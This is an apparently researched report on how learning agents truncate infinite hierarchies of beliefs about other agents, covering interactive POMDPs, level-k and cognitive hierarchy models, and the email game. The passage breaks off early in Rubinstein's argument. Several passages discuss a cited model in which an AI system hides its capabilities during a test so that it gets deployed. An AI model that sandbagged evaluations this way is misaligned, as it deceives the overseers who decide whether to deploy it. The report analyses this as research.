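# Truncating infinite belief hierarchies in learning agents: what depth cutoffs lose, and when asymptotic convergence results help

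## What is an infinite belief hierarchy, and why does a learning agent meet one?

An infinite belief hierarchy consists of an agent's belief about the world, its belief about what other agents believe about the world, its belief about what they believe about its own beliefs, and so on without end. Game theorists introduced the idea to describe people who have to predict one another despite knowing different things. An AI program meets the same structure whenever it plans around people or programs that are planning around it. Because nobody can work through an endless list entry by entry, engineers tend to stop at a chosen depth (truncation), while theorists tend to keep the whole list and prove what happens in the limit. This report examines what truncation loses and how much a proof about the limit helps an agent with finite time and a finite computer.

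### Two firms that must predict each other

Take two firms that sell the same good, an example from Weinstein and Yildiz (2006), in *Impact of Higher-Order Uncertainty*. The price is θ − q₁ − q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the amounts the firms supply and θ is the strength of demand, which neither firm knows for certain. Production costs nothing, so firm 1 earns q₁(θ − q₁ − q₂). Its best response, meaning the choice that does best for it given what it expects the other firm to do, is

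q₁ = ½E₁[θ] − ½E₁[q₂]

where E₁ stands for firm 1's expectation. The trouble is the last term. Firm 2 picks q₂ by the same rule, so q₂ depends on what firm 2 expects of demand and of firm 1. Putting firm 2's rule into firm 1's, then firm 1's into that, and so on, brings in one new expectation each time:

- first order, E₁[θ]: what firm 1 expects demand to be;
- second order, E₁E₂[θ]: what firm 1 expects firm 2 to expect demand to be;
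- third order, E₁E₂E₁[θ]: what firm 1 expects firm 2 to expect firm 1 to expect demand to be.

There is always a leftover term about somebody's supply, so the substitution never finishes.

Averages are enough here only because the best response is linear. In general, each order of belief is a probability distribution, as Harsanyi (1967) defined it in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*. Player 1's first-order belief is a distribution P₁¹(U₂) over the payoff functions U₂ that player 2 might have. The second-order belief P₁²(P₂¹) is a distribution over player 2's possible first-order beliefs, and the order-k belief is a distribution over the other player's possible beliefs of order k − 1. With n players, each has n − 1 first-order beliefs and (n − 1)² second-order beliefs, so in a six-player game each player has 5 first-order, 25 second-order and 125 third-order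 beliefs. Harsanyi blamed this "infinite regress in reciprocal expectations" for slow progress in the theory of games in which players lack information about the rules.

We can also describe the two firms' choices without the regress, by using the concept of a Nash equilibrium. This is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. If it is settled between the firms that θ = 1, supplying ⅓ each is a Nash equilibrium. An epsilon-Nash equilibrium is looser, requiring only that no player can gain more than epsilon by changing its strategy alone. If both firms supply 0.3, each earns 0.12. Either could earn 0.1225 by moving to 0.35 alone, a gain of 0.0025, so supplying 0.3 each is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium for any epsilon of 0.0025 or more.

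But the definition of equilibrium gives a firm a way to check strategies without showing how to find them. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, add that a game can have several equilibria with no clear way to choose among them, and that an equilibrium strategy offers no guidance against an opponent who is playing something else. In either case, the agent must again ask what the other agent believes.

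### Common knowledge, the easy infinite case

Some infinite belief hierarchies are easy to understand. When two people sit across a table and look at each other, each believes that they have eye contact, believes that the other believes it, and so on forever. *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty* (Kets, 2012) compares this with a sentence about the Watergate burglary, in which Dean did not know that Nixon knew that Dean knew that Nixon knew. That sentence has only four levels but is much harder to hold in mind. Kets's explanation is that a single low-order fact, the eye contact, fixes every level above it, whereas each level of the Watergate sentence could have been true or false.

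A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on at every order, as with eye contact. Knowledge up to order k includes only the first k of these levels. If a ministry sends each of two firms the demand figure in a private letter, both know the figure, which is order 1, but neither necessarily knows that the other does. A public announcement supplies all the orders at once. Game theorists often write "common belief" instead, because beliefs can be false. Strict common knowledge is a demanding condition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* describes weaker versions, including approximate common knowledge, as more plausible where the strict kind seems impossible.

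### Types

Harsanyi avoided listing the orders by describing a model that generates them. In this model, four random draws determine each firm's costs and finances (e₁ and e₂) and how much each firm finds out about the other (f₁ and f₂) before the firms choose. Both firms know the joint probability distribution of the four draws. Firm 1 sees only e₁ and f₁, and that pair is its type, a complete description of its private information. Firm 1 can use its type and the joint distribution to calculate how likely each type of firm 2 is. Each type of firm 2 has its own probabilities for the types of firm 1. Together, these probabilities determine the firms' beliefs at every order.

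In a small example from Kets, Ann and Bob are unsure whether a state is high or low, and each has four possible types. One of Ann's types is certain that the state is high and splits its probability evenly between two of Bob's types. Both of Bob's types are also certain that the state is high, but one is certain that Ann believes it is low. So this type of Ann gives probability ½ to "Bob believes that Ann believes low". We can also work out her beliefs at order ten or order one hundred from the same table, which lists each type's beliefs about the state and the other player's type.

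Two entries can be enough to represent an infinite hierarchy. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) describes a human who tests whether an AI system reports its capabilities truthfully, while the system believes that it is being tested for dangerous capabilities. The first entry is the real test, where the human is certain of the first entry and the system is certain of the second. The second entry is the test the system imagines, where both are certain of the second entry. Following these pointers from entry to entry generates the full infinite tree. The two entries also yield the prediction that a highly capable system will hide its capabilities and that the human, who can see them directly, will decline to deploy it.

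Using a small table means assuming that everybody agrees on it. Harsanyi's firms, for example, both know the joint distribution. Weinstein and Yildiz point out that most economic models go further and identify a player's type with its first-order belief, which amounts to assuming that everything above first order is common knowledge. To find out whether such tables leave out any hierarchies, somebody had to build the space of all hierarchies and check whether it was consistent.

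Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information*, did so, and Brandenburger and Dekel, in *Hierarchies of beliefs and common knowledge*, later gave a more elementary construction. Oyama (2015), in lecture notes also titled *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Common Knowledge*, lays out the elementary version for two agents. Write Θ for the set of possible states of the world and Δ(X) for the set of all probability distributions on a set X. Then build upwards:

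X₀ = Θ

X₁ = X₀ × Δ(X₀)

Xₖ = Xₖ₋₁ × Δ(Xₖ₋₁)

A point in X₁ is a state of the world plus the other agent's first-order belief. A point in X₂ adds the other agent's second-order belief, and so on. An agent's hierarchy is a list (δ¹, δ², δ³, …), where δᵏ is the agent's belief of order k, a distribution on Xₖ₋₁.

In most such lists, the orders contradict each other. A list is coherent if neighbouring orders agree on everything they both cover. Suppose firm 1's first-order belief gives high demand a probability of 0.7. Its second-order belief is a joint distribution over demand and firm 2's opinion of demand, and summing it over firm 2's possible opinions must also give high demand a probability of 0.7. For any coherent list, Kolmogorov's extension theorem, a standard result in probability theory, guarantees exactly one distribution over states and the other agent's entire hierarchy that matches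 the list at every order.

One gap remains. A coherent agent might still give weight to the other agent's being incoherent. So the construction keeps only the agents who are certain that the other is coherent, then only those who are certain that the other is certain of it, and so on. What survives is a set T* with the property

T* = Δ(Θ × T*)

up to relabelling. A type is a distribution over states of the world and types of the other agent. This is Harsanyi's notion of a type, arrived at from the other end, and T* is the universal type space. Any ordinary type space (under mild continuity conditions) sits inside it.

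The technical conditions matter. Heifetz and Samet (1998) proved that a universal space exists even without any notion of nearness between states, but in that setting a coherent hierarchy does not always describe a type. For knowledge, as opposed to probability, *The Hierarchical Approach to Modeling Knowledge and Common Knowledge* (1999) finds that whether a countable list of levels suffices may depend on how rich the states are. Closeness between hierarchies can also be defined in different ways. In the usual version (the product topology), closeness constrains only finitely many orders at a time, which is convenient for truncation. Hellwig (2016) shows that the match between hierarchies and distributions survives under other notions of closeness that guarantee desirable continuity properties for strategic behaviour.

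### A learner among learners

The standard model of a lone agent that learns while it acts is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The agent cannot see the state of its environment, but its actions change that state with known probabilities, and it receives noisy observations and rewards. It tracks the state by Bayesian updating, which multiplies each state's probability by the probability of the latest observation given that state, then rescales the results to sum to 1. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

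Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the model with a game-show puzzle. A tiger is behind one door (payoff −100) and a prize is behind the other (payoff 10). Listening has a payoff of −1 and indicates the wrong side 15% of the time. With one move left, opening a door is better than listening only if the agent is more than 90% certain where the tiger is. Starting from even odds, one growl from the left makes the agent 85% certain that the tiger is there, and a second makes it about 97% certain, so the agent listens twice before opening the other door.

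A second player in the room may open doors and disturb things between growls. The agent could treat this player as noise with fixed probabilities. Growls are then less informative, and the agent can never learn how the other player behaves, because its model doesn't represent that player. Or the agent can include the other player and its beliefs among the things it is uncertain about, as in interactive POMDPs. Those beliefs include beliefs about the agent, so the hierarchy returns.

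Garrido-Merchán (2026) states in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that an agent may treat the others as part of the environment exactly when their behaviour stays fixed, which rules out others that are learning too. A learning opponent's next move depends on the beliefs it has formed, some of which are about the agent trying to predict it.

*A Game-Theoretic Principle for Pricing Data as a Commodity* (Casaburi, Piccioli and Vivo, 2025) describes a game in which players estimate the bias of a coin from past tosses, pay a fee to bet on the next one, and split the pot among those who guess right. More data sharpen a player's estimate, but the best bet also depends on how the others bet, so a player who is confident of heads may still do better betting tails. The others' bets depend on their own estimates, and therefore on which tosses they have seen. This leads to a regress of beliefs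 about others' beliefs, which the model cuts off by assuming that players who hold only the public record are unaware that anyone has more.

### Well defined, but not computable

The universal type space shows that infinite hierarchies make sense, but it is of very little help to a programmer. If the world has just two states, a first-order belief is one number between 0 and 1. A second-order belief is a joint distribution over the two states and the other agent's number, and in general no finite list of numbers describes it. A third-order belief is a distribution over objects of that kind. Mertens and Zamir prove that finite models can come arbitrarily close to any part of their space that is closed under the players' beliefs, but a model that closely matches the agents' beliefs need not closely match their behavior.

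Cutting off the hierarchy at a finite depth does not by itself restore computability. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) proves that beliefs nested two or more levels deep are, in their general form, partial functions, undefined for some of the lower-level beliefs they should cover. The usual remedy is to restrict which nested beliefs an agent may hold.

The agent must then choose an action. *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) notes that finding an exact best response to opponents of uncertain depth requires solving a POMDP, which can be undecidable (no program answers every case correctly), and uses an approximation instead. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call optimal solutions with arbitrary nesting "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a program can get closer and closer to them without ever finishing.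 *Strategic Type Spaces* (2026) instead tries to shrink the hierarchy by fixing one game and keeping only the information relevant to playing it.

The difficulty, then, comes more from trying to allow for every hierarchy an agent's opponents might have than from infinite depth. A two-entry table generates an infinite hierarchy, and any laptop can handle it.

### The regress about one's own uncertainty

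A learning agent can face an infinite belief hierarchy even when there are no other agents to reason about. Suppose it does not know the probability that a coin lands heads, so it holds a distribution over that probability. If it is also unsure which distribution to start from, it may place a prior over the possible priors. It may then be unsure about that prior too, and so on without end.

A learner's beliefs about probabilities are easy to confuse with the regress of beliefs about other agents' beliefs, because those probabilities may describe an opponent. In fictitious play, a classic learning rule, an agent assumes that its opponent draws actions from a fixed but unknown distribution. It represents its uncertainty about that distribution with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard prior for unknown probabilities. Both layers of probability are part of the learner's own beliefs, and it attributes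 no beliefs to the opponent.

The type spaces above deal only with beliefs about other agents. Mertens and Zamir, like Foxabbott and colleagues, require each player to put probability 1 on its own actual lower-order beliefs. An agent in these models may be unsure about anything except its own beliefs, so a well-behaved universal type space is no evidence that a stack of priors over priors is harmless or even needed.

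### Convergence in depth and convergence in time

"It converges" can mean two unrelated things in this subject. Convergence in depth means that the answer settles as the agent includes more levels of the hierarchy. Weinstein and Yildiz write firm 1's equilibrium supply as the series

q₁ = E₁[θ]/2 − E₁E₂[θ]/4 + E₁E₂E₁[θ]/8 − …

If every expectation in the series equals 1, the running total goes 0.5, 0.25, 0.375, 0.3125, 0.344 and so on towards ⅓, without any data arriving.

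Convergence in time means that beliefs or behaviour settle as data accumulate. For example, a learner that keeps to one level of belief throughout might estimate how often a coin lands heads from the observed frequency. If the true rate is 60%, its typical error is about 0.15 after 10 tosses, 0.05 after 100 and 0.005 after 10,000.

Convergence in depth and convergence in time do not imply each other. A firm can compute the series to the hundredth term using a badly wrong estimate of demand, and a bettor can know a coin's bias to several decimal places without knowing how rival bettors reason. Agents that learn about each other face both problems at once, since each new observation can shift beliefs at every order. *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* notes that such beliefs can oscillate without settling on any distribution. Theorems that prove convergence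 in time for such agents need further conditions, such as a grain of truth, which means that each agent's prior gives positive weight to what the others actually do.

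## How do agents cut the hierarchy off?

The firm in the supply example can stop its series after a few terms because each term has half the weight of the one before. Most agents have no such series, so they have to choose a level at which to stop reasoning about the other agent and decide what to assume about everything deeper. The methods differ mainly in this assumption, though one avoids a cutoff altogether.

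### A fixed depth

The best-known cutoff in AI research is the finitely nested interactive POMDP, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi present with two agents, i and j. An interactive state pairs a physical state with a model of j, and agent i's belief is a probability distribution over interactive states.

Subintentional models of j predict its actions without attributing beliefs or goals to it, for example by treating all its actions as equally likely. An intentional model is a type, as in Harsanyi's theory, and consists of j's belief and j's frame. The frame covers what j can do and observe, how its actions affect the world, what it gets rewarded for and how far ahead it plans. Given an intentional model, i predicts what j will do by working out j's best action.

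The levels then build up from the bottom:

- A level-0 belief is a distribution over physical states. A level-0 agent is an ordinary POMDP agent that treats anything the other agent does as noise in the environment.
- A level-1 belief is a distribution over physical states and the other agent's level-0 models.
- A level-l belief is a distribution over physical states and the other agent's models of level l − 1 or lower.

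The set of interactive states at level l is ISₗ = S × Mₗ₋₁, with IS₀ = S, where S is the set of physical states and Mₗ₋₁ contains models of the other agent up to level l − 1, including subintentional ones. An agent with truncation depth l keeps l layers of belief about the other agent and replaces the deeper layers with noise or some other simple behaviour.

After each action and observation, i has to revise the probability of every pair. The update goes as follows:

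1. For each model of j, work out which action j would take. If several actions are equally good for j, split the probability evenly between them.
2. Use both agents' actions to work out how the physical state changes.
3. For each observation that j might now receive, update j's belief as j would, and carry the new belief forward as part of the model of j.
4. Multiply the probability of each resulting pair by the probability of what i itself observed, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1.

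The procedure is recursive because it includes updating j's belief. If j is a level-1 agent, updating its belief requires predicting i, which may require updating a model of i's belief, and so on down to level 0, where the update is an ordinary POMDP belief update. The procedure also assumes that neither agent can see or directly alter the other's model, so j's beliefs change only through j's observations, and i learns about those beliefs only through their effects.

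### The tiger game with two players

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the update by adding a second player to the two-door tiger game. Growls are still 85% accurate, but each player now also hears a creak from one of the doors or silence, and these sounds indicate the other player's last action with 90% accuracy. If either player opens a door, the tiger is placed behind a random door for the next round. The payoffs are the same as in the one-player game and do not depend directly on the other player's action. Agent j matters to i only because j can open a door, after which the growls i has already heard no longer help i locate the tiger.

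Suppose that i is a level-1 agent. It assigns probability 0.5 to the tiger being behind the left door, and it knows that j does too. Agent i listens. It works out that a player at 0.5 does best to listen, so it is certain that j also listens and that the tiger stays where it is. Agent j hears a growl from the left or the right, which moves its probability to 0.85 or 0.15, but i does not know which growl j heard. The table shows i's probabilities before and after it updates on its own observation, a growl from the left and no creak.

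| Where the tiger is | j's new probability for the left door | i's probability before its own observation | i's probability after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

The top two rows of the last column sum to 0.85, so i is as confident about the tiger as a lone player would be after one growl. But i now also gives a probability of 0.745 to j leaning towards the left door as well. A second growl from the left, again without a creak, makes i about 97% certain that the tiger is on the left and about 70% certain that j is equally confident. If so, j is probably about to open the right-hand door and reset the game.

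A level-0 agent cannot reason this way. It assumes that on every move j opens each door with probability 0.1 and listens with probability 0.8. These are the probabilities for j's last move when i knows nothing about j's belief. As in the one-player game, a player with one move left opens a door only when it is more than 90% certain where the tiger is, so if all beliefs are equally likely, it opens each door a tenth of the time. In a three-move game where i again starts out knowing nothing about j's belief, a level-1 agent predicts that with two moves left j will open the left door with probability 0.009, listen with probability 0.966 and open the right door with probability 0.025. The better prediction raises i's expected payoff in games of two or three moves but makes no difference in a one-move game.

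Creaks are also more useful to a level-1 agent. If i hears one, j has probably just opened a door, which resets the tiger's location, and will not open one again during the next two moves. Agent i can then discard its earlier beliefs and act on two new growls.

### What each level costs

Suppose agent i considers M models of agent j at each level. To predict j, i has to solve each of these models, and each may contain M models of i that also need solving. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi put the total at about Mˡ POMDPs for a level-l agent. With ten models per level, moving from level 1 to level 3 raises the number from about ten to about a thousand. Solving even one POMDP over a finite number of steps is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Over an infinite number of steps, the problem is undecidable.

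Nested beliefs are also hard to write down. In the tiger game, even a level-1 belief consists of two curves, one for each position of the tiger, and these curves can have any shape. A level-2 belief is a distribution over pairs of such curves.

*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* replaces the distributions with random samples. At each level, the agent keeps N "particles", each a guess at the physical state and a model of the other agent. It moves every particle forward, weights it by how well it fits the latest observation, and resamples. The agent doesn't have to represent every possible belief, and adding particles improves the approximation. But every particle that represents a nested belief needs N particles of its own, so 100 particles per level become 10,000 at level 2 and a million at level 3.

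Hoang and Low (2013), in *Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions*, avoid this growth by assuming that both agents can see the state of the world. They call the resulting model a nested MDP (an MDP is a POMDP without hidden state). At level 0, an agent plans against an opponent that acts at random. At level k, it plans against a mixture of opponents from levels 0 to k − 1, weighted equally unless it has better information. Because neither agent has private information about the world, each has a single policy at each level, which every higher level can reuse. Reaching level k therefore requires solving about 2k MDPs, and the total computation grows in proportion to k × h × |S|², where h is the number of steps the agent plans ahead and |S| is the number of states.

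Full visibility is a strong assumption, so Hoang and Low also offer a compromise. Their agent treats its own view of the world as imperfect but predicts the other agent as if that agent could see everything. In the tiger game, a j that could see the tiger would open the prize door on every move. Agent i would therefore conclude that it could never hear two growls about the same tiger position, and it would never become confident enough to open a door. Hoang and Low reply that real agents often have accurate sensors. They prove that, for a level-0 agent, the error in each action's value shrinks in proportion to the inaccuracy of the agent's sensing and movement. This supports using the compromise for a robot with good cameras, but not for a player who mishears 15% of growls.

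### Level-k players and cognitive hierarchies

Economists use a similar recursion to describe how people play games they have not seen before. It starts with a base-level model s₀, often a player who chooses at random, and repeatedly takes best responses:

s₁ = BR(s₀), s₂ = BR(s₁), …, sₖ = BR(sₖ₋₁)

A level-k agent plays sₖ because it assumes its opponents are at level k − 1. Level-0 players need not exist. In *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form*, Schipper and Zhou (2024) treat level 0 only as a belief held by level-1 players.

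The standard example is the beauty contest game, in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Random picks average 50, so in a large group a level-1 agent picks 33.3, a level-2 agent picks 22.2, and the guesses at higher levels approach 0, the Nash equilibrium.

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, change what a player believes about the others. A player who does k steps of thinking expects to meet a mixture of everyone who does fewer. The share of the population that does k steps follows a Poisson distribution,

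f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!

where τ is the average number of steps. Camerer and colleagues chose this distribution because each further step asks more of a person's working memory, so the ratio of k-step players to (k − 1)-step players should fall as k rises. If that ratio is τ/k, the Poisson distribution follows. They find that a τ of about 1.5 fits data from many games. At that value, 22% of players do no steps, 33% do one, 25% do two and 13% do three. Fewer than half a percent do more than five, so in calculations Camerer and colleagues simply stop once the remaining shares are tiny.

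A k-step player knows the relative sizes of the groups below it but ignores everyone else. Its belief that an opponent does h steps is

gₖ(h) = f(h) / (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)) for h < k, and 0 otherwise.

When τ = 1.5, a two-step player thinks that 40% of the others choose at random and 60% do one step. It expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and picks 26.7. Repeating the calculation gives these guesses:

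| Steps of thinking | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess (τ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 22.5 |

Both columns converge as depth increases, the level-k guesses to 0 and the cognitive hierarchy guesses to about 22.3. With each extra step of reasoning, a level-k agent moves its whole belief to the next group, while a cognitive hierarchy player adds one more group to its mixture. The deeper groups contain so few people that adding them hardly changes the mixture. If the population is a cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5, the average guess is about 33.5 and the winning number is about 22.3. A level-5 agent that picks 6.6 will lose to almost anyone who reasoned for one or two steps, despite reasoning more deeply than they did. Camerer and colleagues argue that, in general, a level-k agent's belief gets further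 from the true mixture as k grows, while a cognitive hierarchy player's belief gets closer to it.

An agent can also learn τ as it plays. *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* puts level-k agents and cognitive hierarchies into games with many moves and gives the modelling agent a Gamma distribution over τ, with parameters a and b and a mean of a/b. After m rounds in which the opponent has played at levels k₁ to kₘ, the estimate of τ becomes

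(a + k₁ + … + kₘ) / (b + m)

An agent that starts with a = 3 and b = 2 has an estimate of 3/2 = 1.5. If its opponent then plays at level 3 for four rounds in a row, the estimate rises to (3 + 4 × 3)/(2 + 4) = 2.5. A level-k agent solves roughly one MDP per level, once, and can reuse the solutions. An agent that responds to a mixture has to solve its MDPs again whenever its estimate changes, because the best responses at each level depend on the weights. The framework has not yet been tested in experiments.

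Different literatures number levels differently. In an interactive POMDP, a level-0 agent already plans its own actions against a noisy environment. An economist would call that agent level 1 if the noise is random play, and the same is true of Hoang and Low's level-0 agent. A claim that two levels are enough is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how level 0 is defined.

### Influence diagrams, solved from the bottom up

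All of these methods let agents disagree about each other. Foxabbott and colleagues also let them disagree about which game they are playing. In their example, an AI system mistakes a test of its honesty for a test of dangerous capabilities. Their paper represents each agent's view of the game as an influence diagram, a graph that shows the chance events, decisions and payoffs, and what each agent knows when it decides. Their two-entry table kept the whole infinite hierarchy, whereas a finite-depth version replaces the bottom with fixed behaviour.

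A depth-0 diagram fixes the policies of all agents but one, leaving that agent with an ordinary decision problem. In a depth-k diagram, agents hold beliefs about diagrams of depth k − 1 or lower. A solver finds the best responses at the bottom, writes them into the diagrams one layer up as fixed policies, deletes the beliefs they replace, and repeats until no beliefs remain.

Foxabbott and colleagues work through the testing example at depth 3. The bottom layer contains an assumption that the system will report its capabilities truthfully. In the test the system imagines, the human cannot see the system's capabilities, gains 1 by deploying a weak system and loses 5 by deploying a strong one. A human who expects honest reports will therefore deploy the system if it reports low capabilities and not otherwise. One layer up, the system wants to be deployed, so it always reports low capabilities.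 At the top, the human in the real test expects this. This human can see the system's true capabilities and wants an honest system, so they deploy it only if the report is true.

The prediction that the system will hide its capabilities depends on that first assumption about honesty, even though it is made at the cutoff, three levels away from the real decision. Suppose the imagined human at the bottom expects random reports instead. In the example, the system has high capabilities with probability 0.1. Random reports reveal nothing, so deploying the system is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 to this human, who will deploy it whatever it reports. The system then has no reason to hide its capabilities.

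Cutting the hierarchy off here makes computation easier and also avoids an odd kind of equilibrium. In the infinite version, a Nash equilibrium can have the human acting at random in the test that the system imagines, because the human is certain that the test isn't happening and the definition of equilibrium doesn't constrain how they would act in it. But the system believes that the test is real and that the human is rational, so it has no reason to expect random behaviour. Solving from the bottom up avoids this problem because every policy written into a diagram is a best response to the beliefs at that depth.

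### Closing the loop instead

A finite type space, such as Ann and Bob's table, keeps every order of belief because each type's beliefs refer to types already in the table.

The two firms from the supply example show how this works. Suppose that each firm is either an optimist, which expects demand to be 1.1, or a pessimist, which expects 0.9. Each firm thinks that there is a 70% chance that the other is of the same type. Write q_H for an optimist's supply and q_L for a pessimist's. The best-response rule from before then gives:

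q_H = ½(1.1) − ½(0.7q_H + 0.3q_L)

q_L = ½(0.9) − ½(0.3q_H + 0.7q_L)

The solution is q_H = 0.375 and q_L ≈ 0.292. The infinite series gives the same value for q_H. An optimist expects demand to be 1.1, expects the other firm to expect 1.04, expects the other firm to expect it to expect 1.016, and so on, so the series is 1.1/2 − 1.04/4 + 1.016/8 − … = 0.375. Solving the two equations therefore gives the exact sum without computing infinitely many terms.

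Types can also stand in for hierarchies of other kinds of belief. *Invariance and hierarchy-equivalence* (2022) describes how types determine coherent hierarchies of lexicographic beliefs, which are ranked lists of probability distributions where the later ones only break ties.

The drawback is that the table can't represent every hierarchy. For example, it has no row for a firm that is certain that its rival is certain that demand is 2. Closing the loop also removes the bottom layer, which was the obvious place to start calculating. The firms' mutually consistent strategies must now be solved for together, which is easy when the equations are linear. In general, this means finding an equilibrium, and there may be several.

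Sometimes the structure of a game makes the deeper levels redundant, so nobody has to choose a depth or a table. *Structured Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Dependent Types* (2020) studies games in which players have private beliefs about a hidden quantity and can see one another's actions. Given the hidden quantity, a player needs only the public record of actions to predict what the others privately believe. It can therefore calculate its second-order beliefs, which are its beliefs about the others' private beliefs, from the public record and its own first-order belief, so the hierarchy provably stops at the second step without losing anything.

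### Discounting the future

Agents that plan ahead also cut off a series in time. Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1, that the discount factor is γ, and that the agent ignores everything from step H onwards. The most it can miss is

γᴴ + γᴴ⁺¹ + γᴴ⁺² + … = γᴴ / (1 − γ)

If γ = 0.99, the largest possible total is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. To miss at most 1 of that, the agent needs a number of steps H such that 0.99ᴴ ≤ 0.01, which means at least 459 steps. Reducing the error by another factor of ten takes about 229 more. With γ = 0.9, 44 steps reduce the error to 1% of the maximum.

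Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi reach the same formula through value iteration, which calculates the value of a plan of n steps from the values of plans of n − 1 steps. This calculation is a contraction, meaning that applying it to any two guesses about the values shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its previous size. Repeating it therefore leads to the same answer from any starting guess, and the agent can work out in advance how many repetitions it needs.

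Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi prove the same result for an agent whose level l stays fixed while the number of steps grows, so it doesn't extend to the belief hierarchy. The values converge for each l, but the theorem doesn't bound the difference between the values that levels l and l + 1 converge to. An agent that plans 459 steps ahead still has to decide how deeply to model the other agent at each step.

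In a one-shot game, the payoffs determine whether higher-order beliefs lose weight, and how fast. The beauty contest ends after one move, so the discount factor has no effect. A player's best guess is two-thirds of the average it expects. Because the others reason the same way, the guess is also four-ninths of what the player expects the others to expect the average to be, and a belief of order k has weight (⅔)ᵏ. The weights shrink because the rules set the target at two-thirds of the average. If the target were the average itself, every order would have weight 1, and no depth would be safe to ignore.

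### What a cutoff assumes

An agent that cuts off the hierarchy makes three separate assumptions:

- a depth at which to stop;
- a base-level model that describes behaviour at the bottom;
- that the other agents reason less deeply than it does.

Designers often choose the depth to fit the computation available, which has little to do with how the other agent thinks. When a game has several moves, the other agent's play may show that the chosen depth is wrong. In Schipper and Zhou's example, a level-3 agent expects a level-2 opponent but may see it make a move that no level-2 agent would make. In their version of level-k thinking, the agent then assumes that the opponent is at the highest level below its own that is consistent with the move. This is a sensible repair, but the agent considers only levels below its own, so it will mistake an opponent that reasons more deeply than it does for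 one that reasons less deeply.

The choice of base-level model strongly affects which actions a level-1 agent can explain. An action is rationalizable if it survives when players repeatedly discard actions that could never be best responses to the opponents' remaining actions. Schipper and Zhou prove that for any rationalizable action, some base-level model makes it a best response for a level-1 agent. Anyone who can choose the base-level model after seeing the data can therefore explain any rationalizable action with a single level of thinking, so researchers have to fix the model in advance for their estimates of people's levels to be meaningful. They usually choose random play, partly for convenience. Camerer and colleagues call it a placeholder and note that it gives every action some probability, which stops a single unexpected choice from ruling out the model.

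There is some evidence that people do assume others reason less deeply than they do. Camerer and colleagues cite findings that people are overconfident about their relative skill. They also tested a version of their model in which players recognise that others might do as many steps of reasoning as they do. This version fitted five data sets less well. It also requires solving for a fixed point at every step, because players at the same step must predict one another correctly. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009) treats the cognitive hierarchy as a special case of a broader theory in which players underestimate how strongly others respond to payoffs. Its experiments found such "downward looking beliefs" in some games.

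The assumption that other agents reason less deeply is much harder to defend as a design rule for software. If two copies of the same depth-l program meet, each will model the other as having a depth of at most l − 1. Both will be wrong, and increasing l in both copies won't help.

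## When does a cutoff change the answer?

Stopping at depth k is harmless if no belief above order k could change what the agent does. In some games, higher-order beliefs matter however large k is. The standard example is Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), in which two players want to act together and keep confirming to each other that the time is right.

### Two generals and an unreliable mail system

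*Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (Strzalecki, 2014) uses a version in which two generals face a common enemy. The enemy is equally likely to be strong or weak, and each general either attacks or stays home. General 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Enemy strong | General 2 attacks | General 2 stays home |
|---|---|---|
| General 1 attacks | −2, −2 | −2, 0 |
| General 1 stays home | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

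| Enemy weak | General 2 attacks | General 2 stays home |
|---|---|---|
| General 1 attacks | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
| General 1 stays home | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

Attacking a strong enemy is always a mistake. Attacking a weak one has a payoff of 1 if the other general also attacks and −2 if not. If the other general attacks with probability p, the expected payoff is 3p − 2, so attacking is better than staying home only when p is above ⅔. If a public announcement made it common knowledge that the enemy was weak, both generals attacking and both staying home would be Nash equilibria.

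Only general 1 learns how strong the enemy is, and there is no announcement. If the enemy is weak, general 1's computer emails general 2's computer, and each computer automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations. Each message has a small probability ε of being lost (unrelated to the epsilon in epsilon-Nash equilibrium), and the exchange ends when one is lost. The generals can't influence the emails. They choose after the exchange ends, and each knows only how many messages its own computer has sent and received.

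If ε = 0.01 and the enemy is weak, the generals send 100 messages between them on average. A general who has sent and received a total of k messages knows that the enemy is weak, knows that the other general knows it, and so on through k orders. After a typical exchange, each general therefore has about a hundred orders of knowledge.

### Why they never attack

Rubinstein showed that the generals still stay home, no matter how many messages get through. The argument starts with the least informed general and works upwards:

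1. If general 1 has sent nothing, it knows that the enemy is strong and stays home.
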